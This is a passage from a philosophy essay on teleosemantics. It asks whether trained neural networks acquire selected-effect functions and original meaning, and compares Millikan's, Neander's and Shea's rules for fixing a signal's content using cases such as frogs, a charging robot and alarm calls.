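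Garson and Papineau also discuss addiction. Drugs such as cocaine and nicotine trigger dopamine release whether or not they benefit the body, and this strengthens the synapses that led the person to take them. They find it natural to say that the resulting behaviour has the function of getting the drug. Evolution never favoured this process, which is a by-product of a mechanism for learning about real rewards. The example is not decisive, because one could also describe addiction as a malfunction of that mechanism. But if Garson and Papineau are right, a selection process can create functions even when it has no function of its own, and a machine's learning would not need an evolutionary past to create them.

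Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, groups several of these histories under the name *stabilised functions*. An effect can become a stabilised function through natural selection, through learning with feedback, or by helping an individual organism to persist. For example, an animal that finds shade on hot days survives to find shade again partly because it has done so before. Shea limits persistence to organisms, which excludes objects such as rocks. An outcome is robust if the system produces it from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions. Shea calls an outcome that is both robust and stabilised a *task function*.

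### Functions for signals that have never occurred before

Selection can only act on things that have already had effects, so it cannot have favoured a signal that occurs today for the first time. According to Millikan, such a signal gets a derived function from the mechanism that made it. In her example, the mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors met, its new colour has the derived function of hiding it against that yellow.

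Bees' dances work the same way. A returning forager performs a waggle dance whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly to the place it indicates. When a new patch of flowers opens, the forager may dance a combination of direction and length that no bee has danced before. Selection favoured the mechanisms behind the dance because a fixed rule related dances to the location of nectar, and that rule also covers the new combination. The new dance therefore has the function of sending bees to a particular place, and it can be false even the first time it is performed, if there is no nectar there.

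Garson and Papineau also assign derived functions to some learned associations. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before food arrives comes to expect food at the sound. On the simplest account, its brain connects neurons that fire together, whether or not the connection does any good. Garson and Papineau do not count this as selection within a lifetime, because no benefit feeds back to select the connection. Instead, they hold that the connection derives its function from the mechanism that produced it, which evolution favoured for forming associations that match the regularities of the animal's surroundings.

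One could likewise say that the rat's synapse gets its function from an evolved mechanism for learning by reward. Garson and Papineau prefer to say that the learning creates the function directly, but they admit that in familiar cases the function is the same either way. The choice matters more for machines, because their learning mechanisms did not evolve. If a machine's learned states have only derived functions, those functions must therefore come from the purposes of the people who built it.

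### The functions of designed devices

A simple thermostat contains a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, one metal shrinks more than the other, so the strip bends until it closes a switch that turns on the boiler. The strip looks like a sender and the switch like a receiver, and the bending seems to mean that the room is too cold. A control program can do the same job by storing a number that stands for the temperature and turning on the boiler when the number falls below 19.

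These devices can malfunction. Philosophers of technology treat an artefact's function as a standard it can fail to meet, and *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (De Ridder 2006) examines an argument by Peter Kroes that does this. But the strip is in the thermostat because an engineer wanted a warm room and knew how metals behave, so its function comes from the engineer's intentions. Intentions are already about things, so an explanation of original meaning that relied on such functions would be circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

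The circularity is a problem for explaining where meaning first came from, but it doesn't show that things with designers can't have meaning of their own. Breeders chose sheepdogs for the way they respond to sheep, but nobody concludes that a sheepdog's perceptions are about sheep only because the breeders intended them to be. Thermostats have something like a breeding history too. A manufacturer that keeps making a model because it heats rooms reliably, and drops one that doesn't, is selecting designs for their effects.

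The breeders, however, could only choose among dogs that already behaved in various ways, whereas an engineer can draw a circuit and assign each part a job before anything has worked. Shea allows both routes for his task functions, since deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. It is harder to say whether assigning a job to a part does anything for the machine that contains it.

### Dretske on meaning that does no work

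In *Machines and the mental*, Dretske (1985) argues that machines lack something essential to being a thinker. In his view, they have information and can use it, but their behaviour never depends on what their internal signs mean.

Dretske's main example is a dog that police have trained to find marijuana. When the dog smells the drug, some condition in its brain makes it wag its tail. This condition means that marijuana is present, in the sense that it reliably occurs with marijuana. But *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, by Beckermann, quotes Dretske as holding that "it isn't the fact that it means this that explains the tail movement". The physical condition explains the movement, and would explain it whatever the condition meant. He thinks the same is true of machines, while a person who smells marijuana and signals with a finger does so *because* of what the internal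 sign means.

The argument is most convincing when applied to a program. Suppose a programmer stores a number under the label "room temperature". If she changes only the label, to "water level", the program runs exactly as before. A meaning that consists only in her intentions may explain why she wrote the program, but it has no effect on how the program runs once it is written.

Dretske then has to show that meaning can have effects. He points out that relations can be causes. The difference in weight between a bowling ball and a basketball can tip a balance, although neither ball contains the difference. Similarly, a doorbell's ring means that someone is at the door because rings are correlated with visitors. Living with that correlation changes how a person's brain processes the sound, and so how the person reacts to it, which is why the meaning helps to explain the behaviour.

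Beckermann replies that this removes the difference Dretske wants to draw between people and dogs. He describes a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run to the kitchen at the sound. On Dretske's account of the doorbell, the meaning of the bell explains what Hasso does. The same is true of the police dog, since it learned its response through training.

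Beckermann also denies that the bell's actual meaning causes Hasso's behavior. Suppose the owner decides that from today he will ring the bell only when it rains. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. In Beckermann's view, Hasso runs because of the meaning he has come to associate with the bell, whatever the bell really means.

This is a good objection to the claim that a signal's *present* correlations explain behaviour. It is a weaker objection to teleosemantics, which explains meaning by a signal's history. On a teleosemantic view, the state that the bell produces in Hasso still means food, because his response to it was useful when there was food. On the first rainy day, that state is false. His history with the bell explains both why the state means food and why it makes him go to the kitchen.

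On this reading, Dretske's argument counts against programmed machines but not against those that learn. He seems to have accepted this, as he later wrote to Daniel Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that *acquired* original meaning, but not one that had it when it was created. In his 1988 book he still held that some form of learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

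Jerry Fodor objected that this needs a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period when it can be wrong. He argued that any such line is arbitrary. The objection is fair, though biological functions have vague beginnings too, and no particular generation of penguins was the first whose flippers were for swimming.

### Dennett's coin detector and the sleeper's robot

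Dennett rejects the contrast between people and artefacts. In an essay he first circulated in 1986, he describes an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q. Inserting a worthless metal disc sometimes does the same, and we call that a mistake. We call the device a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-disc detector, only because of what its makers and users want it for.

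Now someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. For some years American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't distinguish them. The unchanged machine goes into the same physical state as before, but quarter-balboas are now the right coins and US quarters count as fakes.

Dennett says that the state's meaning on the machine's first day in Panama depends on how the machine got there. If the local drinks company chose it for its ability to detect balboas, detecting balboas is already its function, and the first balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although later ones may come to mean something once somebody notices how useful the machine is and starts using it to detect balboas.

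Most of Dennett's opponents would agree with all this, because they think the machine has only derived meaning. His next example is harder for them. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Nobody can promise to look after you for that long, so you build a robot to carry the capsule. It has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots that compete for the same supplies. You will be unconscious, so it must also make its own plans, and some of these may go against your interests.

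According to the view Dennett opposes, the robot's states have only derived meaning, because you built it for your own purposes. But Richard Dawkins describes animals as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. If being built to serve something else rules out original meaning, we don't have it either. Dennett accepts that our meaning is derived too, and he thinks that where the history leaves open what a state is for, there is no further fact about what it means.

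Dennett acknowledges one difference between the two cases. The robot had an engineer with thoughts and plans, whereas natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. Our functions, unlike the robot's, can therefore explain how meaning arose from things that had none. In the regress that Papineau describes, a chain of derived meanings can end with us but not with the robot. Although Dennett calls our meaning derived and Papineau calls it original, both trace it to selection, which has no meaning itself.

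Even so, Dennett is right that the robot's signals can be wrong without an interpreter, although they owe their functions to a designer. Nobody is interpreting the signals two centuries after the launch, but if one leads the robot to a dry riverbed in search of water, the mistake still affects the robot's success, whether or not anyone finds out. In ordinary examples of derived meaning, such as a fuel gauge, the signal depends both on a designer for its function and on someone to interpret it.

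Unlike a simple coin detector, the robot learns from its errors, so over the years it will keep some internal states because they led it to water or energy. Those states could get functions from their own record of success. In that case even Dretske would allow them original meaning, and it would no longer matter much who built the robot.

### Whether thermostats would represent

The thermostat seems to meet the teleosemantic requirement easily. It has something like a sender and a receiver, its parts have functions, and its signal can be false, as when someone holds a match to its bimetallic strip in a freezing room and the boiler stays off. Critics take this as a reason to reject the theory, arguing that if even a thermostat represents the temperature, representation is too common to be interesting. Burge objects to representations in bacteria in the same way.

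One reply is to accept that the thermostat has a signal with very simple content. This leaves open whether the thermostat understands or feels cold. But the content seems to add nothing to the explanation of its behavior, because an engineer can explain everything the thermostat does by describing the metal and the switch.

Some enzymes remove wrong amino acids as proteins are made, and a standard textbook describes one of them as correcting its own errors. Alexander Rosenberg points out that such molecules can in principle be described in purely physical terms. Dennett replies that to say what the physical description explains, biologists still need to know what counts as an error. The same is true of the thermostat. Without the idea that its signal is supposed to correspond to the room's temperature, we could say that a lit match bends the metal, but not that it causes an error.

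The other reply is to add conditions, but most of the likely ones exclude too much or too little. Requiring functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions would exclude the thermostat but not the bacteria, so it would not satisfy Burge. Requiring learning would exclude both, but also any perceptual state an animal is born with. Shea's robustness condition does not clearly exclude the thermostat, since a thermostat brings the room to the same temperature on mild and freezing days.

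A more promising condition comes from Dretske, who thought that a state represents something at a distance, and not merely the nearest thing that triggers it, only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing. The thermostat detects the room's temperature only through the temperature of its strip, and can't learn another way. This is a reason to deny that its signal is about the room, but it doesn't clearly show that the signal is about nothing. Many simple animals would also fail the condition.

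Accepting minimal content therefore seems the better reply, as long as nobody treats such content as evidence of a mind. Accepting it also makes the thermostat less important to the argument about machines than it first appears. The thermostat's signal has a function, but that function comes almost entirely from the thermostat's makers.

A thermostat can also learn its settings. Suppose it has to get the room to 19 degrees by seven in the morning. It starts the boiler at different times, measures the result and keeps the settings that work. No engineer chose the final setting, which the thermostat kept because of what it did in this particular house. On Garson and Papineau's view, the setting may well have a function of its own, provided that the rival settings count as competitors. If Artiga is right that learning can involve a kind of reproduction, even a philosopher who thinks functions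 require copying might agree.

A critic could say that the function still belongs to the engineers, because they decided what would count as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree about trained language models. They contrast these models with a photocopier, whose copies mean what the writer of the original meant. Developers set a model's goal, but the learning process selects the internal states that serve it. If those states have come to track conditions in the world because doing so improved the results, then on this account they can have meaning that does not depend on an interpreter. The sheepdog example supports this view, since the breeders also decided what would count as success.

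## Whether training a neural network is a kind of selection

The thermostat learned its settings by trial and error, but gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks, does not try out alternatives in this way. If functions come from selection, the parts of a trained network may have functions of their own only if gradient descent counts as selection or is close enough to it.

### One weight, changed in two ways

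Take a network with a single weight w, and suppose that its error is (w − 3)². The best value is 3. Training starts at w = 1, where the error is 4. The derivative of the error is 2(w − 3), which is −4 at this point, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives

w ← 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

and the error falls to 2.56.

A simple selection process would instead make two variants of w, 0.9 and 1.1. Their errors are 4.41 and 3.61, so it keeps 1.1 and discards 0.9. Continuing this way, it reaches 3 in twenty rounds. Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slope flattens, and w is about 2.98 after twenty steps.

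The selection process keeps 1.1 because it performs better than a competing value. Gradient descent computes 1.4 from the slope at 1, without comparing it to an alternative. It does this before any network with a weight of 1.4 has produced an output, so 1.4 isn't chosen for its performance. Gradient descent also doesn't check whether the new value reduces the error. With a step size of 1.1, w would jump from 1 to 5.4 and the error would rise from 4 to 5.76. Gradient descent would keep the new value anyway, while the selection process would reject it.

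But both processes change the weight because of how it affects the error. If the error had been (w + 3)², both would have lowered w. Both also hold w in place once it is right. If something pushes it from 3 to 3.2, gradient descent moves it back to 3.16, and the selection process picks 3.1 over 3.3.

### Copying, retention and explanation by effects

By the strictest test, a single training run is not selection. Kingsbury requires copying, as does Millikan, but each step of gradient descent overwrites the old weights. Even if the new network counts as an altered copy of the old one, the lineage has only one member at a time, and no member leaves more descendants than another.

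Garson and Papineau require only that some members of a competing population outlast others because of what they do. Different parts of the same network might be such a population, though the possible values of w are not, since only one exists at a time. Suppose two weights, a and b, both feed the output, and the error is (a + b − 3)². If a is 3 and b is 0, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so b stays at 0, although it would have grown if a had been smaller. One weight's success therefore affects the other's prospects, which isn't true of Kingsbury's rocks.

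Training can eliminate parts as well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network first memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right and did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, and after that the memorising components disappeared. For a while the network had two ways of producing the same answers, and training kept one of them. This is quite close to the case of the rat with two synapses. Not every part of a network has an alternative like this, though, so on this test only some parts would have functions.

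Gradient descent does best on the third test, explanation by effects. The derivative measures how the error changes as a weight changes, and each step adjusts the weight in proportion to that derivative. The weight's effect on the error always feeds back to the weight, whereas in the conditioned dog nothing feeds back to the connection between bell and food.

A critic could object that the derivative measures what a slight change to a weight *would* do, not what its present value *has done*. That is true of any single step. But training takes many steps, and each one depends on the errors the network made with the weights it had at the time. A weight that settles near 3 does so because of how the network performed over many steps.

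Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that training is a form of artificial selection. They see a "crucial disanalogy" in that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights towards lower error. They think this is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They are probably right about randomness, since a breeder who could direct mutations would still be selecting if she compared the results. A more serious difference is that gradient descent involves no competition between weight configurations. Goldstein and Levinstein pass over this when they write that configurations that reduce error are more likely to be retained, which implies such a competition.

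### Random mutation that amounts to gradient descent

How much the missing rivals matter depends partly on a mathematical result. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest form of *neuroevolution*, which trains a network by random mutation. The procedure changes all the weights at once, adding to each a small random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and then calculates the new error. The strict version accepts the mutation only if the error has not risen, and otherwise restores the old weights. A looser version also accepts a mutation that raises the error by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the rule stricter.

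They proved that, as the mutations shrink towards zero, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with random noise added. In the looser version, the learning rate is βσ²/2. The one-weight network shows roughly why this happens. Suppose w is 1, σ is 0.1 and the rule is strict. Half of the mutations lower w, and the rule rejects them. The other half raise it by about 0.08 on average. The average change over all attempts is therefore about 0.04, in the direction that gradient descent would take. (Under the strict rule, this average stays the same however steep the slope is, so the match is with a variant of gradient descent that ignores steepness.)

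Whitelam and colleagues also checked the result numerically, on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. The largest had eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights and biases. The average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. Individual runs scattered around this average, and in a test of the looser rule they bore little resemblance to it.

The proof assumes that the error depends only on the weights, but developers usually measure it on a different random batch of data at each step. The result is exact only for vanishingly small mutations. With larger ones, a network can still learn, but differently. The proof requires only one network and its latest mutant, not a population, and it doesn't extend to more elaborate kinds of neuroevolution, in which populations of networks interact or mutations change a network's wiring.

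A proof that two procedures arrive at the same weights doesn't show that they create the same functions, because on the selected-effects theory functions depend on history. Still, the proof makes it awkward to grant functions to the mutating network and deny them to the other. As the mutations shrink, the discarded variants differ less from the ones that survive, so it is hard to see why their brief existence should matter so much.

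The same mathematics also gives sceptics their best argument. Whitelam and colleagues adapted the proof from physics, where the equation describes a particle drifting towards lower energy against strong friction. Nobody thinks the particle's final position has a function. So if a weight has a function, that can't be merely because the weight moved down a slope.

The reply has to be that the force on the particle depends only on where it is, whereas the weight changes because the training procedure compared the network's output with a target and fed the difference back to the weight. The rat's synapse differs from a boulder on a beach in much the same way. This reply seems right, but it bases the case for functions on feedback from effects, and a resemblance to natural selection then adds little to that case.

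### What the Price equation adds

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts natural selection and gradient descent into one formula. He starts from the Price equation, an identity that biologists use to divide up any change in the average value of a trait:

Δθ̄ = Δq · θ + q′ · Δθ

Here θ stands for the values of the variants, q for how common each variant is, and q′ for how common it is after the change. The first term is the change that comes from some variants becoming more common than others. The second is the change in the variants themselves.

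Read literally, the equation separates selection from gradient descent. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 1.1 are equally common at first, so their average is 1. Discarding 0.9 raises the average to 1.1, and the first term accounts for the whole change. Gradient descent has only one variant, which can't become more or less common, so the second term accounts for the whole change from 1 to 1.4.

Frank unites them by rewriting the first term as M × f. In a population, f is the slope of success against the trait, and M is the variance of the trait. If individuals with a trait value of 1.1 have a relative fitness of 2 and those with 0.9 have a relative fitness of 0, the slope is 10 and the variance is 0.01, which gives a change of 0.1. In gradient descent, f is the slope of performance at a single point, here 4, and M is the step size, 0.1, which gives a change of 0.4. The update depends only on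 M and f, so Frank argues that the formula applies whether they come from a population or from a calculation at one point. His full law adds a term for bias, such as momentum from earlier steps, and another for noise. With these terms, it covers most learning algorithms.

He says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis and that it begins as a notational partition of change. The law is so general that fitting it is weak evidence about functions. Newton's method, for example, also fits, with M equal to 1 divided by the curvature of the error. In the one-weight example the curvature is 2, so the step is ½ × 4 = 2, and w goes straight from 1 to 3. A student could do this calculation on paper, and nobody would call it a process of selection.

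The two processes also differ in what M is, even though they share a formula. In a population, M depends on which variants exist, and strong selection can use up the variation until mutation restores it. In gradient descent, an engineer chooses the step size, and there is no variation to use up. Frank suggests that methods that combine gradients from many past steps treat the network's earlier weights somewhat like a population spread out over time. But those weights never competed with the later ones, which replaced them whether or not they were better.

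### Answers that compete for reward

Reinforcement learning does involve competing alternatives. Late in training, developers may have a language model write several answers to the same problem and then reward the right ones. Suppose it writes eight answers, two are right, and the rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. One common kind of method raises the probability of each right answer in proportion to 0.75, its reward minus the average, and lowers the probability of each wrong answer in proportion to 0.25. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so the method doesn't change the probabilities.

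The variant answers here all exist, they have different results, and the successful kind becomes more common. They also compete, since whether a kind of answer becomes more common depends on how well the others did. Garson and Papineau count reward learning in rats as selection, and it is hard to see on what grounds they could exclude this kind of training.

However, gradient descent still changes the weights. Training tries out different answers rather than different weights, so it directly selects a tendency to answer in certain ways. Rats present a similar problem, because the reward follows the behaviour and not any particular synapse. Dopamine may solve this by strengthening only the synapses that took part. Gradient descent assigns credit more precisely, because it changes each weight according to its own contribution to the answer. An internal state that helps to produce rewarded answers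 could therefore have the function of doing so, even if it first arose in pre-training, as long as the rewards now help to keep it.

Rewards can also come from people's preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a method in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimization, uses no second model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair while lowering that of the rejected one. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat both methods as processes that select internal states. The second method is a less clear case of trial and error, since the pairs can come from a fixed collection and the model need not have written either answer.

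### Selection by developers

Developers also select among whole networks. They train versions with different settings, save copies called *checkpoints* during training, test them, and keep the best. They copy a successful model onto many machines and often build its successors from it. They withdraw products that do badly. This process involves competition, copying and differences in success, so it could count as selection even for a philosopher who thinks selection requires reproduction.

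Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that it is "less clear" whether trained models undergo the relevant kind of selection than whether they learn. But they say models arguably undergo it at least as much as other human artefacts do, because people make many choices in designing and building them.

Selection among checkpoints is coarse. Picking the best of eight amounts to three yes-or-no decisions, while a large network has billions of weights. The choice can explain why this network is in use rather than another, but it explains very little about why a particular part works as it does. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, but it has had a vast number of generations to shape their parts.

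Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats families of models as evolving organisms. He argues that competition between models favours those that preserve the distinctions needed for predicting text. The argument explicitly assumes that models inherit traits from earlier models, vary, and succeed or fail because of that variation. How far real families of models meet these assumptions is an empirical question about the companies that build them. Dalla Riva also proves which distinctions an ideal predictor must preserve, but he says this does not prove that realistic gradient descent will converge on them.

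Selection by developers also raises the thermostat worry again, since developers usually choose a model with some purpose in mind. The worry is weaker when developers keep a model because its answers proved useful in ways nobody planned.

### By-products of training

Even if training creates functions, it doesn't give one to everything in the network. Suppose a second weight, v, makes no difference to the error. The derivative of the error with respect to v is zero at every step, so plain gradient descent leaves v at its random starting value. After training, v is as much a part of the network as w, but its value has nothing to do with any effect it had.

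Other by-products change along with something useful. Suppose w also determines a second output, equal to 2w, that does not affect the error. When w goes from 1 to 1.4, the second output goes from 2 to 2.8. It rises each time the error falls but does not help lower it, much as the noise of a heart does not help circulate blood. If developers later began to score the second output, it could acquire a function then.

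In Nanda's experiment, the memorising components also lasted for some time after the general method had developed. They had once been the network's only way of getting the answers right, so they had a history of lowering the error. But on a theory that counts only recent selection, they may have lost their function before they disappeared.

Random mutation produces more accidents of this sort than gradient descent does. Mutation changes all the weights together, so a useless or slightly harmful change in one weight survives whenever the changes in the others help enough. If a network has 7,489 weights, like the largest that Whitelam and colleagues tested, and all of them matter equally, their formula for the strict rule implies that the random part of the change in any one weight is about 150 times as large as the useful part in a typical step. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according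 to that weight's own effect on the error. So although it discards no rivals, it connects a weight's value to the weight's effects more closely than this simple kind of selection does.

Any feature found in a trained network may be a by-product of training. Its activation may correlate well with something in the world without having helped to lower the error. Finding out whether an animal's trait is a by-product usually means guessing about the animal's ancestors. With a network, developers can save the weights throughout training and calculate how each weight was affecting the error at the time. They can also train the network again from the same starting point with the suspected benefit removed. If the feature still develops, that benefit was not needed to explain it.

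## What fixes the content of a signal

Even if a signal has a sender, a receiver and a function, it may not be clear what the signal is about. Teleosemanticists disagree about this even for simple animals. Their standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In the frog's usual surroundings most of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet on a wire. A cell in its eye fires in response to the pellet, as it would to a fly, and the firing triggers the tongue. Whether the firing is a mistake depends on its content, and the main theories use different rules to determine content.

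### Three rules and a frog

On Millikan's rule, a signal's content depends on the past occasions when receivers of this kind did what kept them in existence. The content is the condition in the world that, matched to the signal, explains their success. Millikan calls such an explanation *Normal*, with a capital N because Normal conditions need not be common. In the frog, the receiver is the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue, and its function is to get food. It succeeded when there was food where the tongue landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the content on this rule is therefore *frog food here*, not *fly* or *small dark thing*. Papineau's rule, which is also based on the receiver's success, gives much the same result for simple signals.

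Neander's rule starts from the sender. Selection favoured sensory systems that respond to certain causes by entering certain states, and on her view each state represents the cause that the system was selected to respond to in that way. A frog's eye can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. The content of its signal is therefore *something small, dark and moving*. The eye also responds to the light that reaches it, but Neander excludes light from the content because responding to light was only a means of responding to the object. On her rule, the signal is true when the frog snaps at a pellet. It can still be false, as when a frog with certain brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

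Shea starts from the task function of the whole system. An internal state correlates with many things, and he thinks its content is fixed by the correlation that most directly explains how the system achieves that function. The cell's firing correlates with small dark things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that small dark things are often food. The correlation with flies may be weaker, but it explains the feeding without that addition. Shea's answer is something like *fly* or *flying nutritious object* at a particular place, and he thinks no fact about the frog determines which of the two is correct. He prefers this to plain *food* because frogs use other mechanisms to catch other prey.

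A few test cases show where the rules disagree:

| What triggers the tongue | Millikan: frog food | Neander: small, dark, moving thing | Shea: fly or flying nutritious object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | true | true | true |
| An inedible pellet | false | true | false |
| An edible pellet thrown past the frog | true | true | unsettled |
| A hand, after brain damage | false | false | false |

Shea also allows content to come from a match in structure. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for nearby places tend to become active together. The rat can use these links to plan a route, so the match between the links and real distances helps explain how it arrives. To choose between possible matches, Shea suggests asking which one would most improve performance of the task if it were more accurate. In an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, people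 learned to change one cartoon bird into another by adjusting the lengths of its neck and legs. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched differences in both lengths taken together. A closer match with leg length alone would have helped people less, so similarity in both lengths is the better candidate for the content.

### A robot looking for its charger

Shea's example is a toy robot that moves along a line to a charger. One register, r, varies with the robot's position, and another, t, holds a target value. The robot computes δ = t − r and uses it to set its wheel speed. Suppose the charger is 80 cm from the left end of a workbench and the robot is at 30 cm. If r is 30 and t is 80, then δ is 50, so the robot moves right until δ reaches 0. At first t changes at random, but when the robot happens to reach the charger, recharging fixes the current value of t. The robot then keeps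 returning to the charger, which gives that value of t a history of success.

Suppose the robot works out its position from the brightness of a lamp at one end of the bench. On Millikan's rule, a δ of 50 means the charger is 50 cm to the right, because that is the condition in which the resulting movement got the robot recharged. Shea's rule gives the same content. The signal also correlates with a difference in brightness, but that correlation explains the robot's success only because brightness depends on position.

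Neander designed her rule for animal senses. If we extend it to the robot, the charger can't be part of the content, because nothing in the robot responds to the charger from a distance. The signal would represent a difference in brightness or, at most, a distance along the bench.

If someone moves the charger to the other end of the bench and leaves the lamp alone, the robot still goes to 80 cm and stops. Its signal of 0 is false according to Millikan and Shea, because the charger isn't there. On the extended version of Neander's rule the signal is true, because the robot is at its target brightness. An engineer who wants to know why the battery ran down needs to know that the robot went to the wrong place for a charge, even though a test of the light sensor would find nothing wrong.

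Millikan and Shea differ less over δ than over the other registers. Millikan needs to identify a sender and a receiver for each signal. Shea can say directly that r represents the robot's position and t the charger's location, because together these explain how the robot reaches the charger. But he accepts that t could equally well represent *the location of something worth reaching*, since the charger has been the only such thing in the robot's history so far.

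### Whether content can go beyond what the sender detects

Paul Pietroski invented a case to show that rules like Millikan's attribute too much. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's rule, the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red.

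The flag shows what attracts the kimu, but not that the state was correct when it led the kimu to the snorf. Millikan distinguishes what causes a representation from what it represents. Shea thinks our intuitions are unreliable here, partly because we imagine the kimu consciously seeing red. If the kimu are as simple as his robot, he is willing to say that they represent the snorf-free direction.

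Neander's best argument comes from the science of perception. Researchers who study how toads detect prey want to know which visible features the toad's brain picks out, and *small, dark and moving* is a useful answer. Shea objects that he is explaining something different, how behaviour succeeds or fails. If a toad moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that aren't food, it will do badly, but on Neander's rule its signals will all be true. Shea agrees that more complex visual systems represent colour and motion at earlier stages, before they identify an object.

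I would not expect one rule to serve both purposes in so simple an animal.

 

Millikan's and Shea's rules explain mistakes better, though, because catching a pellet and finding no charger are failures that matter to the frog and the robot.

### When most alarms are false

Papineau's imagined vervets, whose eagle calls are mostly false, already suggest that a signal need not be about whatever usually causes it. A simple calculation shows how strongly selection can favour such a signal. Suppose that fleeing from an alarm costs an animal 1, in energy and lost feeding time, and being caught by a predator costs 50. A predator is present at one alarm in ten, and an animal that flees always escapes. The average cost per alarm is then:

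- ignoring it: 0.1 × 50 = 5
- fleeing: 1

Over a hundred alarms, an animal that ignores them loses 500 units of fitness, and one that flees loses 100. Selection therefore keeps the alarm and the response, although there is no predator for 90% of the alarms.

Fleeing lowers the payoff by a total of 90 across the ninety false alarms and raises it by 49 in each of the other ten, or 490 altogether. All of the benefit comes from the alarms when a predator was present, so on Millikan's rule the alarm means *predator*, even if its most common cause is wind in the grass. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao's measure of functional content supports the same reading. Fleeing remains worthwhile as long as a predator is present at more than one alarm in fifty, so the alarm could be wrong almost 98% of the time without any change in its content.

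Shea's rule also requires a correlation, but a weak one is enough when ignoring the signal could mean being eaten. If a predator is nearby at only one moment in a thousand, an alarm that is right one time in ten still raises the probability that one is nearby a hundredfold.

On Neander's rule, the animal may not be wrong so often. If its ears respond to rustling and can't distinguish a predator's rustle from the wind's, the alarm's content may be just *rustling*, and the alarm is true every time. Even then, the alarm doesn't mean *wind*, because selection didn't favour the animal's hearing for detecting wind.

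Under Millikan's rule, an alarm's content depends on what explained success on the occasions when fleeing actually saved an animal, and that was a predator, not a chance of one. The rule therefore also excludes the content *there is at least a one-in-fifty chance of a predator*, which would make all the alarms true. That chance explains why fleeing is a good policy on average, but not why it succeeded on those occasions.

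### Signals that describe and direct

A predator alarm seems to work as an instruction to flee as well as a description. Millikan calls signals that do both *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food, which means both *there is food here* and *come here and eat*. The call's descriptive content is the condition the chicks' response needs in order to succeed, and its directive content is the effect the call has the function of producing. The robot's signal can likewise mean both *the charger is 50 cm to the right* and *move 50 cm to the right*.

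Many teleosemanticists think that signals with both descriptive and directive content came first, and that purely descriptive states, like beliefs, and purely directive ones, like desires, developed later. Artiga argues in his paper on these representations that Millikan's theory leaves no room for that development. On that theory, a signal is a representation only if it has the function of affecting a receiver and some condition explains the receiver's success. The effect is enough to give the signal directive content, and the condition is enough to give it descriptive content, so every representation necessarily has both.

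The usual reply is that a signal has directive content only if it is tied to a particular response. The red-backed salamander's predator signal is tied to foraging less. A person's belief that there is food in the fridge can lead to eating, shopping or cleaning, depending on what else the person wants, so the belief doesn't direct any of them. A signal can still have directive content if it has a few fixed alternative responses. If a rat has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, but only when it is hungry, its representation of the light still counts as pushmi-pullyu (both descriptive and directive).

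Artiga rejects this reply. One of his arguments is that a signal's descriptive content depends on what the receiver needs in order to produce its effects, so a signal with no particular effects to produce seems to have no determinate descriptive content. Papineau's account of beliefs may avoid this problem. He first identifies a desire's content with the effect it has the function of producing, and then identifies a belief's content with the condition under which actions based on it would satisfy whatever desires it is combined with. The belief about the fridge can then have a stable content without a fixed response.

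This helps with beliefs, but pure directives remain a problem. Thirst, for example, has the function of making an animal drink, and drinking helped its ancestors when their bodies lacked water. By Millikan's rule, thirst therefore also describes the body as lacking water. That is quite plausible for thirst, but less so for an order such as "Close the door!", which we would call pointless, not false, if the door were already closed. Artiga's objection therefore seems to show that the theory needs a further condition for pure directives, but simple signals like the hen's call could still have two contents.

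### Do functions leave content indeterminate?

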